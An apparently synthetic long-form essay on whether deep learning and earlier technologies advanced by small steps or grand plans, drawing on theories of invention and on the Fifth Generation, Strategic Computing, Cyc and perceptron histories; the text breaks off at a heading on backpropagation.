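# Small steps or grand plans: what the history of deep learning shows about how technology advances

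## What "evolved" and "designed" technology mean

Deep learning is the method behind today's artificial intelligence, from chatbots to programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers build a program with a very large number of adjustable values, show it examples, and let an automatic procedure change the values until the output is good, rather than writing out the rules themselves. The first crude experiments date from the 1950s, and people who know the history disagree about how the field has advanced since then. Researchers may have arrived at the present systems through modest changes, each kept because it helped at the time, without anyone planning the overall course. Or the decisive advances may have come from people who chose a distant goal and organised the work towards it.

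James Watt's steam engine is an example of evolved technology. Thomas Newcomen's engine had been pumping water out of mines for half a century when Watt added a separate condenser, a vessel where steam could cool without also cooling the cylinder. Watt then had trouble getting the engine to run reliably because steam escaped where the piston fit the cylinder poorly. John Wilkinson's technique for boring cannon turned out to work for cylinders too, though nobody planning a better steam engine would have started with cannon. A commenter tells this story in reply to *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a short essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

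The Apollo programme is a typical example of designed technology. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely before the end of the decade. By the end of 1962, before most of the hardware existed, NASA had settled on a plan that used one very large rocket, a craft that would stay in lunar orbit, and a smaller craft that would land and then return to it.

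Apollo was a *grand plan*, a programme that specifies the end system and the main stages towards it before the work begins. Watt's engine came from *small-step progress*, many modest changes that are each useful or testable alone, with no route to the final result planned in advance. Much technology fits neither description. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had a fixed target but no settled way to separate the fissionable form of uranium from the chemically similar form that makes up most of the uranium in the ore. According to Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, the candidates were centrifuges, electromagnets, diffusion through a porous barrier and diffusion through a heated liquid. Each had backers and sceptics, and a combination of methods eventually produced the material. This was a *directed project*, which keeps its target but changes its method as results come in.

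### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the rule. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. "Deep" learning means training a network with many layers.

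The weights begin as random numbers, as Thomas, in *The History of Deep Learning*, explains, so an untrained network produces nonsense. Training corrects this. The program shows the network an example, say a photograph of a cat, and measures how far the output is from the right answer. A procedure called *backpropagation* then starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating for every weight how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

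new weight = old weight − (step size × effect of that weight on the error)

The process then repeats with the next example, often many millions of times. One backward pass gives the figure for every weight at once. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each, which is impractical for a network with billions of weights.

Researchers call the amount of this arithmetic *compute* and count it in single operations (FLOPs). Cheaper compute accounts for much of deep learning's progress. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Jeff Dean of Google credited much of the previous ten years' rapid progress to hardware built for machine learning and to freely shared software (Dean, 2022). A *benchmark* is a shared test with a score, such as a fixed set of photographs with known labels. Progress by small steps requires a way to detect small improvements, and benchmarks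 let a laboratory see that a change has helped by half a percentage point.

A network's weights change in tiny steps during training because of the mathematics of the method, regardless of how people developed it. The steps would be just as small if a committee had designed the whole procedure at once.

### Four claims inside one word

"Incremental" and "evolutionary" are popular words in arguments about AI, and a lot can hang on them. ITIF, in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), looked at past inventions, the digital industry and the history of the AI field, found "Evolution, not revolution" in all of them, and concluded that the case for stringent regulation fails. (ITIF is a technology policy institute in Washington.) But someone who calls a technology incremental may be claiming any of four things:

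- Each new system was a modest modification of an earlier one. This is continuity in design.
- Measured results improved without a sudden jump above the earlier trend. This is continuity in performance.
- Nobody had an overall plan.
- Many people contributed, most of them unknown to the public.

The four often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others. For example, the neural network AlexNet made a leap in image recognition in 2012, but its design had changed little from earlier networks. Karpathy points out that its structure and training procedure would have looked very familiar to Yann LeCun, who was building such networks in 1989. Karpathy gives the credit to people who, with few exceptions, were not trying to make a computer see: the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and those who built the image search and the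 online labour market that supplied the labelled pictures.

The essay *Discontinuous paths* uses a thought experiment to show an extreme case of this separation. An advanced civilisation keeps its nanotechnology locked up near humans, whose lock-picking tools gradually improve. These improvements have no effect on human nanotechnology until one more small improvement lets humans open the door and get the advanced version.

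The steam locomotive, by contrast, was one of the sharpest breaks in design in the history of transport, yet early locomotives were only roughly as good as the horses they replaced. Those that worked English collieries from 1812 made about 2.5 miles per hour fully loaded, according to Usher (1955), in *Technical Change and Capital Formation*. In the trials of 1829, Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* averaged 15 miles per hour and reached 29. Soon afterwards, an engine of similar design covered 15 miles at 36 miles per hour.

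A large number of contributors does not show that nobody was in charge. The atomic bomb project, for example, had an enormous workforce and a single goal. A chart of scores also cannot show what changed in the underlying technology. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration in AI is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and they doubt that benchmark curves can answer the question.

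### Theories of technical change

Historians and economists were debating whether technology advances by small steps or grand plans long before deep learning became important. Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian at Harvard, divided invention into four steps. First, someone perceives that an existing pattern is unsatisfactory. Second, circumstances or deliberate experiments set the stage for a solution. Third, an act of insight supplies the solution. Fourth, a long period of critical revision makes it work. Usher called this process cumulative synthesis because it joins many items that began independently. He thought acts of insight were "numerous, pervasive, and of very small magnitudes", and he considered it naïve to search for the one true inventor of the steam engine.

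If Usher is right, most apparent jumps should turn out, on a closer look, to be a series of smaller steps. His account of steel is a good test, because the first reports did look like a jump. Henry Bessemer's converter refined a charge of iron in about twenty minutes, where the older process needed eight to ten hours for a much smaller one. But when ironmasters tried it, much of the metal they made was brittle. The converter worked only on iron free of phosphorus, and many of the ores in use contained too much. Steelmakers needed a rival furnace, a new furnace lining and more than twenty years before they could treat the whole range of commercial ores.

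Usher also separated acts of insight from acts of skill, which a trained person can perform at will, and held that only skill can be scheduled. The American engineer Frank Sprague signed two contracts with fixed dates, one for an electric trolley system in Richmond, Virginia, and one for a train control system in Chicago. He missed both dates. In Chicago he ran the preliminary test one day late and the full test ten days after that. Sprague had made the inventions that required insight before he signed, and the delays came from illness and mechanical trouble. On this view, a grand plan should work when the necessary insights already exist and stall when it needs new ones by a set date.

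George Basalla, a historian of technology, compared artefacts to living things in *The Evolution of Technology* (Basalla, 1988). In his theory, artefacts such as hammers and steam engines vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and society keeps some and drops others under economic, military, social and cultural pressure. Dix (2012), comparing the book with a later one by Arthur, noted that sudden change is rare on this theory. Basalla did not think the process was blind, though the word "evolved" suggests it. People make the variants and choose among them on purpose, so the nearest biological parallel is the breeding of dogs or wheat.

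In *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2008) compares theories of technology with biological evolution. The three core principles of biological evolution are variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. Three more principles describe how it happens: genes carry the inheritance, mutation and recombination supply the variation, and the process involves no foresight. Brey calls a theory of technology strongly analogous to biology if it keeps the whole core and at least one of the other principles. Basalla's theory keeps only the core, so Brey ranks the analogy as weak. The theory allows for foresight at every step but doesn't require foresight about the final result.

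W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepted this kind of account for improvements but rejected it for radical inventions. He argued that every technology rests on a base principle, the idea of using some effect for some purpose, and that an invention achieves a purpose by a principle new to that purpose. Radar, for example, detects aircraft by sending out radio waves and analysing what comes back, whereas people had previously listened for them. Arthur wrote that radar did not come out of random variation in the radio circuits of the 1930s. By his definition, Watt's engine was an improvement because it added a new component, the condenser, but kept Newcomen's principle, though the engine may have mattered more to the economy than most inventions.

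That is surely true, but it counts only against a theory of random variation, and Basalla did not hold one. Arthur's stronger example is the jet engine, for which he drew on the historian Edward Constant. Aircraft designers of the 1920s knew they could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude, but they also knew that piston engines would get too little oxygen there and propellers would be less effective. Constant called this a "presumptive anomaly", a situation in which the existing technology still works but theory shows that it will fail, or that something quite different would do better. In 1929 Frank Whittle considered rockets, rotating nozzles, a turbine that drives a propeller, and a fan driven by a piston engine. He later thought of replacing the piston engine in that last scheme with a turbine. Every part came from elsewhere, but the combination was still the break with the piston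 engine and propeller that Whittle had been looking for.

So Arthur and Constant expect technology to jump to new principles, using old parts. They think inventors can aim deliberately at a goal but are much less able to plan the whole route to it. Arthur compares the inventor to a climber planning a way up an unscaled mountain, where each obstacle needs its own solution and may force a change of route lower down. If the principle is known and only such obstacles remain, the work becomes development, and focused effort is effective. The bomb project was in that position. A single gaseous diffusion unit could enrich uranium by a factor of at most 1.0043, so engineers had to link thousands of them. The gas also corroded the seals until someone made them from a new plastic, Teflon.

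The economic historian Joel Mokyr allows for both sorts of change. He calls a radical breakthrough a *macroinvention* and an improvement to something that exists a *microinvention*. *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (Mokyr, 1990) takes its title from a term in the study of fossils for long periods of stability broken by quick change. In a survey of modern economic growth, Mokyr wrote that for most of history innovation was a by-product of ordinary business, interrupted by an occasional flash of insight that produced something like the printing press.

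Mokyr then asked what turned innovation into a routine. His answer distinguishes techniques, which are recipes for getting a result, from the "useful knowledge" about nature behind them. This knowledge can be wrong and still produce techniques. Brey repeats Mokyr's example of the theory of the four humours, from which doctors derived bleeding as a treatment for fever. But for innovations to keep following one another, people need to know why they work. That finding helped earn Mokyr a share of the 2025 economics prize, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025). It suggests that planning should get easier as people learn why their methods work, and that a field whose methods nobody fully understands will have to rely on trial and error.

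Giovanni Dosi, an Italian economist, described technology as advancing through periods of steady work separated by jumps. In 1982 he proposed that engineers work inside a *technological paradigm*, a shared model of what the technology is and which problems it poses. The microprocessor is one such paradigm, and its problems include making the parts smaller and the calculations faster. Dosi called improvement along those lines a *trajectory*. Firms can plan ahead within a paradigm because the next problem is clear to everyone. When the paradigm changes, the problems change too, and plans made for the old ones lose much of their value.

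These writers disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because they counted different things. Basalla counted artefacts, Arthur counted principles, and Mokyr counted pieces of knowledge. The same engine can be a small change by Basalla's count and a large one by Arthur's. They still disagree about whether a new principle can arise from accumulated modifications or whether somebody has to look for it.

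### What hindsight does to the record

The main risk in using history to settle that dispute is starting from the technologies that succeeded. Anyone who traces a successful technology back through its ancestors will find an unbroken chain of steps that worked, because a failed step would have ended the chain.

Suppose 64 groups each pursue a different line of research, and in every round half of the surviving lines fail by chance. After six rounds one line is left, and all six of its steps succeeded. A historian who studies only that line will conclude that small steps always work, even though half of the steps taken across all 64 lines failed.

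AI has a large example of what such a history omits. The approaches that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, as a history column in Communications of the ACM points out. They do not appear among the direct ancestors of today's networks, though for decades they were what most people meant by AI. A lineage drawn backwards from a chatbot would pass them by. (There is also an evolutionary account of deep learning itself, which explains its methods by their descent from earlier ones, and it has to face the same difficulty.)

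Hindsight can also make history look more sudden than it was, because popular accounts keep only one date from a longer sequence. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that many famous advances had lesser-known predecessors and that first versions are usually of little practical use. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Arthur mentions that John Tyndall had seen the effect in 1876, and that it took 13 years to get from Fleming's observation to a usable drug.

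Failed plans are much easier to find than failed tinkering. A national programme publishes its targets and budget, so anyone can check ten years later whether it met those targets. A graduate student who tries a modest change to a network and sees no improvement usually doesn't publish the result. Counting known failures will therefore make planning look worse than it is.

Whether a technology counts as evolved or designed also depends on what a historian includes in it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cited the internet as an example of intelligent, top-down design. A critic in Communications of the ACM replied that ARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for a few of the underlying protocols, that even those came out of many failed experiments, and that web pages and search engines owed the agency little. Both have a point, since the protocols had a sponsor with a purpose but most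 of what people now do on the internet did not.

### What would count as evidence

Each of the four claims needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Counts in favour | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Designs changed by modest modification | A specialist from the previous generation could rebuild the new system from a short list of changes | The new system works on a different principle |
| Performance rose smoothly | New results lie on the trend of a measure that people had picked beforehand | One result equals many years of earlier progress |
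| Nobody planned the whole | Papers from the time show people aiming at nearer or different goals | A dated plan names the end system and its stages, and the stages then follow |
| Many people contributed | The result depends on parts made by people with other purposes | One group made the parts as well as the whole |

A base rate gives a starting point for judging the second claim. AI Impacts estimates in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that large jumps are rare, and it has also looked for them in 37 technological trends. On the third claim, the failure of one grand plan proves little until someone compares it with unplanned work on the same problem, done at the same time and with similar funding.

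The small-step account is hardest to defend when a necessary step brought no immediate benefit. The locomotive required few such steps. Colliery owners tried it on short lines where a failure cost little, and it paid for itself there before it was good enough to carry passengers. But a gaseous diffusion unit that enriches uranium by less than half a percent is useless on its own, and nobody would have built the first without intending to build thousands.

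The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman showed, though only in a simulated maze, that selecting for progress toward a goal can make the goal harder to reach. They ran a program that breeds controllers for virtual robots 40 times under each of two rules. The first rule kept the robots that ended up closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. The second ignored the exit and kept the robots whose behaviour differed most from the rest. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that the first rule produced a robot that could solve the maze in 3 of the 40 runs, and the second in 39. The way out of a maze often leads away from the exit for a while, and the first rule discarded the robots that went that way.

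The result is evidence against steering by a fixed goal, so people sometimes cite it against planning. It is equally strong evidence against keeping only the changes that raise a score, which is what a field does when it judges work by benchmarks. If deep learning researchers had to work on an idea for years while it raised no score, then small improvements cannot fully explain the field's progress, and something else, whether a plan or curiosity, kept those researchers going.

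## Planned programmes of the 1980s: Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and Cyc

Around 1980, most people who hoped to build a thinking machine expected to do it with rules. The most promising programs of the day were *expert systems*. To make one, programmers interviewed a specialist, wrote down the answers as several hundred statements of the form "if the patient has this symptom and this test result, suspect that infection", and added a second program to chain the statements into a conclusion. Expert systems worked on narrow problems but took a long time to write. The team behind MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, spent twenty person-years on 475 rules. It was tempting to conclude that general intelligence needed far more rules and far faster computers, and that somebody with enough money could order both. Between 1982 and 1984 a Japanese ministry, an American defence agency and a consortium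 of American companies each tried. (A smaller group of researchers spent the decade on neural networks.)

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year programme. A new institute, ICOT, ran it, and Japanese companies lent ICOT many of its staff for three years each. The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

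The founders chose *logic programming* as the central technology for the new computers before the work began. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts ("Aiko is Ken's mother") and rules ("a parent's mother is a grandmother"), and the machine works out what follows. Each application of a rule is one logical inference, and ICOT wanted hardware that could make enormous numbers of inferences in parallel on many processors. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* divides the decade into three stages. The engineers first developed machines that made one inference at a time, then moved to parallel machines, and finally wrote software for these and looked for applications. ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, and the budget depended on results.

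That is looser than a pure grand plan, but one evaluator in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* still found it too rigid. The evaluator argued that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that the fixed phases and milestones would have suited an industrial development project better. The two descriptions can both be true, because ICOT was free to revise the steps but never changed its commitment to logic programming.

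By 1992 the engineers had a working prototype. It had about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system that shared work among them, a language for programming them, and trial applications in legal reasoning and genetics. One specialist wrote in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the hardware could perform 100 million inferences a second and that the work was "on par with the best in the world". Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism.

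ICOT measured those gains against a single processor, and found that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster. A buyer would have cared more about how the machines compared with an ordinary computer a few years later. Suppose special hardware is ten times faster than ordinary processors but takes five years to design and build. If ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months, they will have caught up by the time the first machine is delivered. They also run existing software. American makers of LISP machines, computers built for the main AI programming language, lost their market to ordinary workstations in this way, as Roland and Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002). ICOT's machines didn't find a market either, and from April 1993 ICOT spent two more years trying to integrate its technology into existing computers.

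### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used the Japanese project to help win money from Congress for its own Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost almost exactly $1 billion. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write a history of the initiative, then stopped supporting their work. They never got complete access to the agency's files, and found better documents in the garages and attics of former staff. Their account is unusually independent for a commissioned history, but it has gaps.

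Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the Strategic Computing programme as a pyramid. Shared facilities, such as a service for making experimental chips, formed the base. The layers above were faster chips, then parallel computers, then AI software for speech, language, vision and expert reasoning. Each layer would make the next one possible, and Kahn was content to wait and see which applications emerged at the top. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to sell the programme to Congress and wanted it to include products with dates. He got three: a robot reconnaissance vehicle for the army, an automated adviser for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders. The plan of October 1983 contained Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's time lines, which ran to 1993.

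The targets were steep. Expert systems at the time held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second.

| Part of the programme | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vehicle | 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Reached 20 km/h on a road in November 1987; DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Advice on threats, tactics and aircraft faults in real time | Some useful components; DARPA cancelled the whole |
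| Naval battle management | Several cooperating expert systems | By 1987 the navy routinely used one that did fifteen hours of staff work in ninety minutes |
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, with 12,000 applied per second | No general tool; contractors wrote a separate system for each task |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Working systems by the end of the programme |
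| Parallel computers | A 1,000-processor machine by 1987 | The Connection Machine, with about 65,000 very simple processors |

According to one draft of the Strategic Computing plan, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". The time lines set dates for several of them, although Usher had held that nobody can schedule an act of insight. Clint Kelly, who ran the programme's applications, asked computer vision researchers what milestones they thought reasonable for the autonomous vehicle. "I took those numbers," Kelly recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers protested, and he settled for a schedule that they still thought too hard.

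DARPA then awarded the contracts in the wrong order. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984, and DARPA soon added an extra public demonstration for the following May. The teams that were going to develop the vehicle's vision technology signed their contracts between January 1985 and some point in 1986. Martin couldn't wait for them, so it bought off-the-shelf parts and concentrated on the demonstrations. The vision system could distinguish tarmac from the dirt beside it, but it made mistakes when other vehicles had tracked dirt onto the road or when low autumn sunlight fell on polished pebbles. Another contractor's routine for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park.

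The vehicle did improve, and in the summer of 1987 it became the first to drive itself cross-country on a route it had chosen, steering around gullies and bushes. That November it passed its yearly demonstration, and the next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to review it. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told them the work was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques. Having to pass a demonstration each year had the same effect as the straight-line rule in Stanley and Lehman's maze, because it rewarded whatever got closest to that year's target.

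Expert systems had a different problem. All three applications needed them, and DARPA wanted one general tool that would serve every application. It paid two Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build rival versions. Teknowledge delivered late and could not integrate all the capabilities it had promised. At IntelliCorp the research leader left, and the remaining researchers each solved a separate part of the problem, but nobody made the parts work together. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's book, argues that better management would not have saved either company. The faster computers arrived as expected, but large collections of rules ran into a combinatorial limit, because the number of possible chains of rules grows much faster than the number of rules.

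Federal budget cuts hit the programme in 1986. A year later Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz compared the agency's approach to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current. He preferred to be a surfer, who watches for a wave and rides it. He thought AI was not a wave, because the existing methods did not scale and money could not produce new ideas. He cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989 and favoured parallel computers. By the time Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, DARPA had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "high performance computing".

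### When every part has to arrive on time

Roland and Shiman concluded that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Gwern makes the same point more bluntly, saying that the grand goals needed every part to work and one part failed.

A planned programme is risky partly because its final system needs several new parts to be ready together. Suppose it needs five, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready by the deadline. The chance that all five will be ready is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. With ten parts it falls to about one in nine. A planner can therefore have good reason to be confident in each part but not in the whole system. When technology advances in small steps, each part has to be useful on its own, so the failure of one has little effect on the others.

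The Apollo programme succeeded even though its spacecraft had, by Roland and Shiman's estimate, more than seven million parts that all had to be compatible. They argue that its engineers had the components in hand or within reach, so when a part fell behind, extra money and people could put it back on schedule. Money could not do the same for a general expert system, because nobody knew how to make one.

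A planner can also back several approaches to each part. If two independent attempts each have an even chance, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one will succeed. But Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were not independent in this sense, because both relied on the same flawed idea. Roland and Shiman point out that backing more varied approaches makes it likelier that one will work, but harder to fit the successful one to everything else. The rival methods of enriching uranium for the atomic bomb avoided this difficulty because they all produced the same material, whereas rival pieces of software are not interchangeable.

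The argument explains less than it may seem to, because an unplanned field that needed the same five parts would also have to wait for all five. It would have no deadline to miss and could use the early parts for other things in the meantime, but it would not get the final system any sooner. The argument also does not fit the Fifth Generation. ICOT's processors, operating system and language were all ready by 1992 and worked together, but the resulting system still had few uses that an ordinary computer could not serve.

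### Cyc

The third programme, Cyc, had only one essential part, a store of common-sense knowledge. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing it in 1984, when he left Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas. He took the name from "encyclopaedia", but he wanted to record what encyclopaedias leave out because readers already know it, for example that a dropped apple falls and that an apple is smaller than a person. Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked this knowledge, and that people would have to enter it by hand, in formal logic.

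The plan for Cyc had stages but no firm dates. People would enter facts and rules until the "knowledge pump" was primed. Cyc would then learn by reading ordinary text and later run its own scientific experiments, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu that Tsai (2025) excerpts in *Obituary for Cyc*. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years.

Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reports that his team had by then put in about a hundred person-years and entered roughly a million statements about 100,000 general concepts. The consortium had already spun the project off as a company, Cycorp. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers at last considered it ready. Lenat died in 2023. Liu's *Cyc* puts the final totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes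 that there is still no evidence of general intelligence.

These totals allow a rough check on the knowledge pump. A million statements in a hundred person-years is 10,000 per person per year. Thirty million in 2,000 person-years is 15,000. If Cyc had begun to learn for itself, the number of statements per person should have shot up, and over about three decades it rose by half. (The two counts may not define a statement in quite the same way, but a working pump would have swamped any difference in definition.)

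Later verdicts on Cyc differ more in tone than in substance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was writing a paper with Lenat near the end of Lenat's life, said that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had "showed us at least part of the way". *Douglas B. Lenat*, a notice to researchers in the field, repeats this judgement. Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that the project's biggest problem from an academic point of view was that it was proprietary. The secrecy probably did more harm than that suggests. Outsiders could not run Cyc against a shared test, so they could not tell whether the latest million rules had helped as much as the first million. This left Lenat largely free to go on believing, for nearly forty years, that the turning point was near.

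### What the money bought

People who defend these programmes usually point to their by-products, and some of those claims hold up better than others.

The strongest argument for these programmes is the training they provided. DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped to produce 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates in computer science by the autumn of 1988. The Fifth Generation engineers at ICOT took research experience back to their companies and built much stronger ties with colleagues abroad. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, said in the Stanford Magazine article *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that "lots and lots of new ideas came out of that".

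The case for hardware is also good, with some qualifications. A service called MOSIS let researchers email a chip design and receive the chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year. Strategic Computing supported MOSIS, but Kahn had started it some years earlier. Gwern counts the parallel computers as a big success because they proved that people could build, program and sell machines with thousands of weak processors. Roland and Shiman are less enthusiastic, noting that the machines were very hard to program for most purposes. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists faster circuits made of gallium arsenide among the things DARPA supported under the programme. They were in the original plan, but DARPA moved that work to the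 missile defence programme in 1984.

Networks hardly belong on the list. Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research, kept it out of Strategic Computing, partly for fear of hostile attention from Congress. The programme gave its own researchers wider access to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in network research by the time the programme took it up in the late 1980s. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of the book, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding.

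Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, reportedly said that DART, a program that planned military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, had within months repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. The claim is often repeated, but Reis was hardly neutral, and as Gwern remarks, the figure may reflect the cost of war, or how poorly the Pentagon had planned transport before, more than the value of DART.

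Robot driving is the by-product closest to today's AI. Strategic Computing paid for Navlab, a Carnegie Mellon van that carried its own computers and graduate students on board. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. Its successor, Navlab-II, used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour on the highway, but its money came from a later DARPA effort on unmanned ground vehicles. Roland and Shiman describe neural networks as a technology that Strategic Computing "discounted". Schwartz began funding some neural modelling after 1987, but he treated his office's basic research money and its Strategic Computing money as one budget, so it is hard to tell which of them paid. The programme does deserve credit for the first van and for keeping the team together. Gwern connects these vehicles to DARPA's later driving competitions and, through those, to Waymo's driverless taxis, but offers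 the first link only as a possibility.

### Planning, the wrong bet or too little compute

The three programmes planned in very different ways, but none reached machine intelligence. ICOT revised its plan stage by stage. DARPA went through at least eight management schemes, and Roland and Shiman found that its official plan bore little resemblance to daily operations. Lenat held to one vision for four decades. If planning style had been decisive, the three programmes' results should have differed more, so planning may not have been the mistake.

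There was also unplanned work on the same kind of problem to compare them with. Dozens of private companies sold expert systems in the 1980s with no national programme to tell them what to build. Most of the AI start-ups that began alongside Teknowledge and IntelliCorp went under, while those two survived by writing custom systems for one customer at a time. By 1994 the US Department of Commerce put world sales of AI systems at about $900 million. The companies found more uses for rules than the planners had, but came no closer to general intelligence. (The comparison is imperfect, because several of these firms, including those two, also took DARPA's money.)

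That points to the technical approach all three programmes shared, which relied on people writing down what a machine should know. Strategic Computing happened to include a test of the alternative. Its speech researchers used statistical models estimated from recordings instead of writing rules for understanding sound. The models captured which sounds go with which stretches of speech and which words tend to follow one another. The speech researchers worked under the same agency, budget crisis and deadlines as the expert-systems teams, and they met their targets.

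Speech recognition may have been an easier problem, and it was easier to score because a transcript is either right or wrong. In the later years DARPA gave all the speech teams the same samples and compared their results at annual meetings, which one office director called "bake-offs". The part of this grand plan that worked best was therefore a directed project that advanced by small steps, with a fixed target, a shared benchmark and freedom over method.

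The third explanation is that no method could have worked on the computers of the time. Gwern cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who held that they failed in those years because computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. This is persuasive about neural networks, but not about systems built on rules. Work on Cyc continued after computing power became cheap and abundant, yet Cyc never began to learn by itself. Even in driving, computing power was not always the limit. DARPA's planners thought their vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision. By the mid-1990s Carnegie Mellon had a Honda whose driving system ran on an ordinary notebook computer, though following a highway is much easier than crossing open country.

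Nobody reached general intelligence by 1993 because there was too little compute. These programmes had also bet on handwritten knowledge, which is why their approaches still had not succeeded once computers were powerful enough. Bad planning made both problems worse by tying ICOT to special hardware and Martin Marietta to its demonstrations. But a sponsor who had backed neural networks in 1983, with the same ten years and the same billion dollars, would probably have missed the deadline too.

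## Image recognition from the perceptron to AlexNet, 1958 to 2012

Neural networks were already an old idea when most sponsors chose not to fund them in the 1980s. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, described the *perceptron*, a device that would learn to tell simple images apart, and the US Navy helped pay for it. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the hardware version, the Mark I, which sensed images with 400 photoelectric cells. Each weight was the setting of an adjustable resistor, and electric motors turned the resistors as the machine learned. AlexNet still learned by adjusting its weights in 2012, but nearly everything else had changed by then, although researchers had usually changed only one or two parts at a time.

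### The perceptron controversy

Only one layer of the perceptron's weights could learn. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on rule-based AI at MIT, proved in their book *Perceptrons* that a single layer cannot make some simple distinctions. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot switch on only when exactly one input is 1. The unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is greater than a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Since t is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

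Adding a middle layer lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One middle unit can detect whether at least one input is on and another whether both are, and the output unit can switch on when the first is active and the second is not. But in 1969 neural network researchers had no good way to train a middle layer, because a wrong output does not show which middle unit caused the error. Minsky and Papert suspected that deeper networks would fail, but they had no proof.

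*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes a gradual decline that began before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group and the one at the Stanford Research Institute had already given up on neural networks, and ARPA had chosen to back the rule-based approach. Minsky encouraged the popular story that the book killed the field, telling an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Rosenblatt carried on until his death in 1971 with Tobermory, a perceptron the size of a large room that he hoped would see, hear and speak. By then he had lost most of his grants, partly because Congress had told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use.

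Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970, complaining that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. He was right, but he could not win back the sponsors. Olazaran argues that a proof about single layers gave no logical reason to abandon deeper networks, and that the decisive factor was the growing power of rule-based AI. Still, researchers had tried to train deeper networks in the 1960s and failed, so a sponsor could reasonably have had doubts without reading the book. Olazaran also thinks the book helped in the long run, because anyone who wanted to revive neural networks knew which problem to solve first.

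### The inventors of backpropagation

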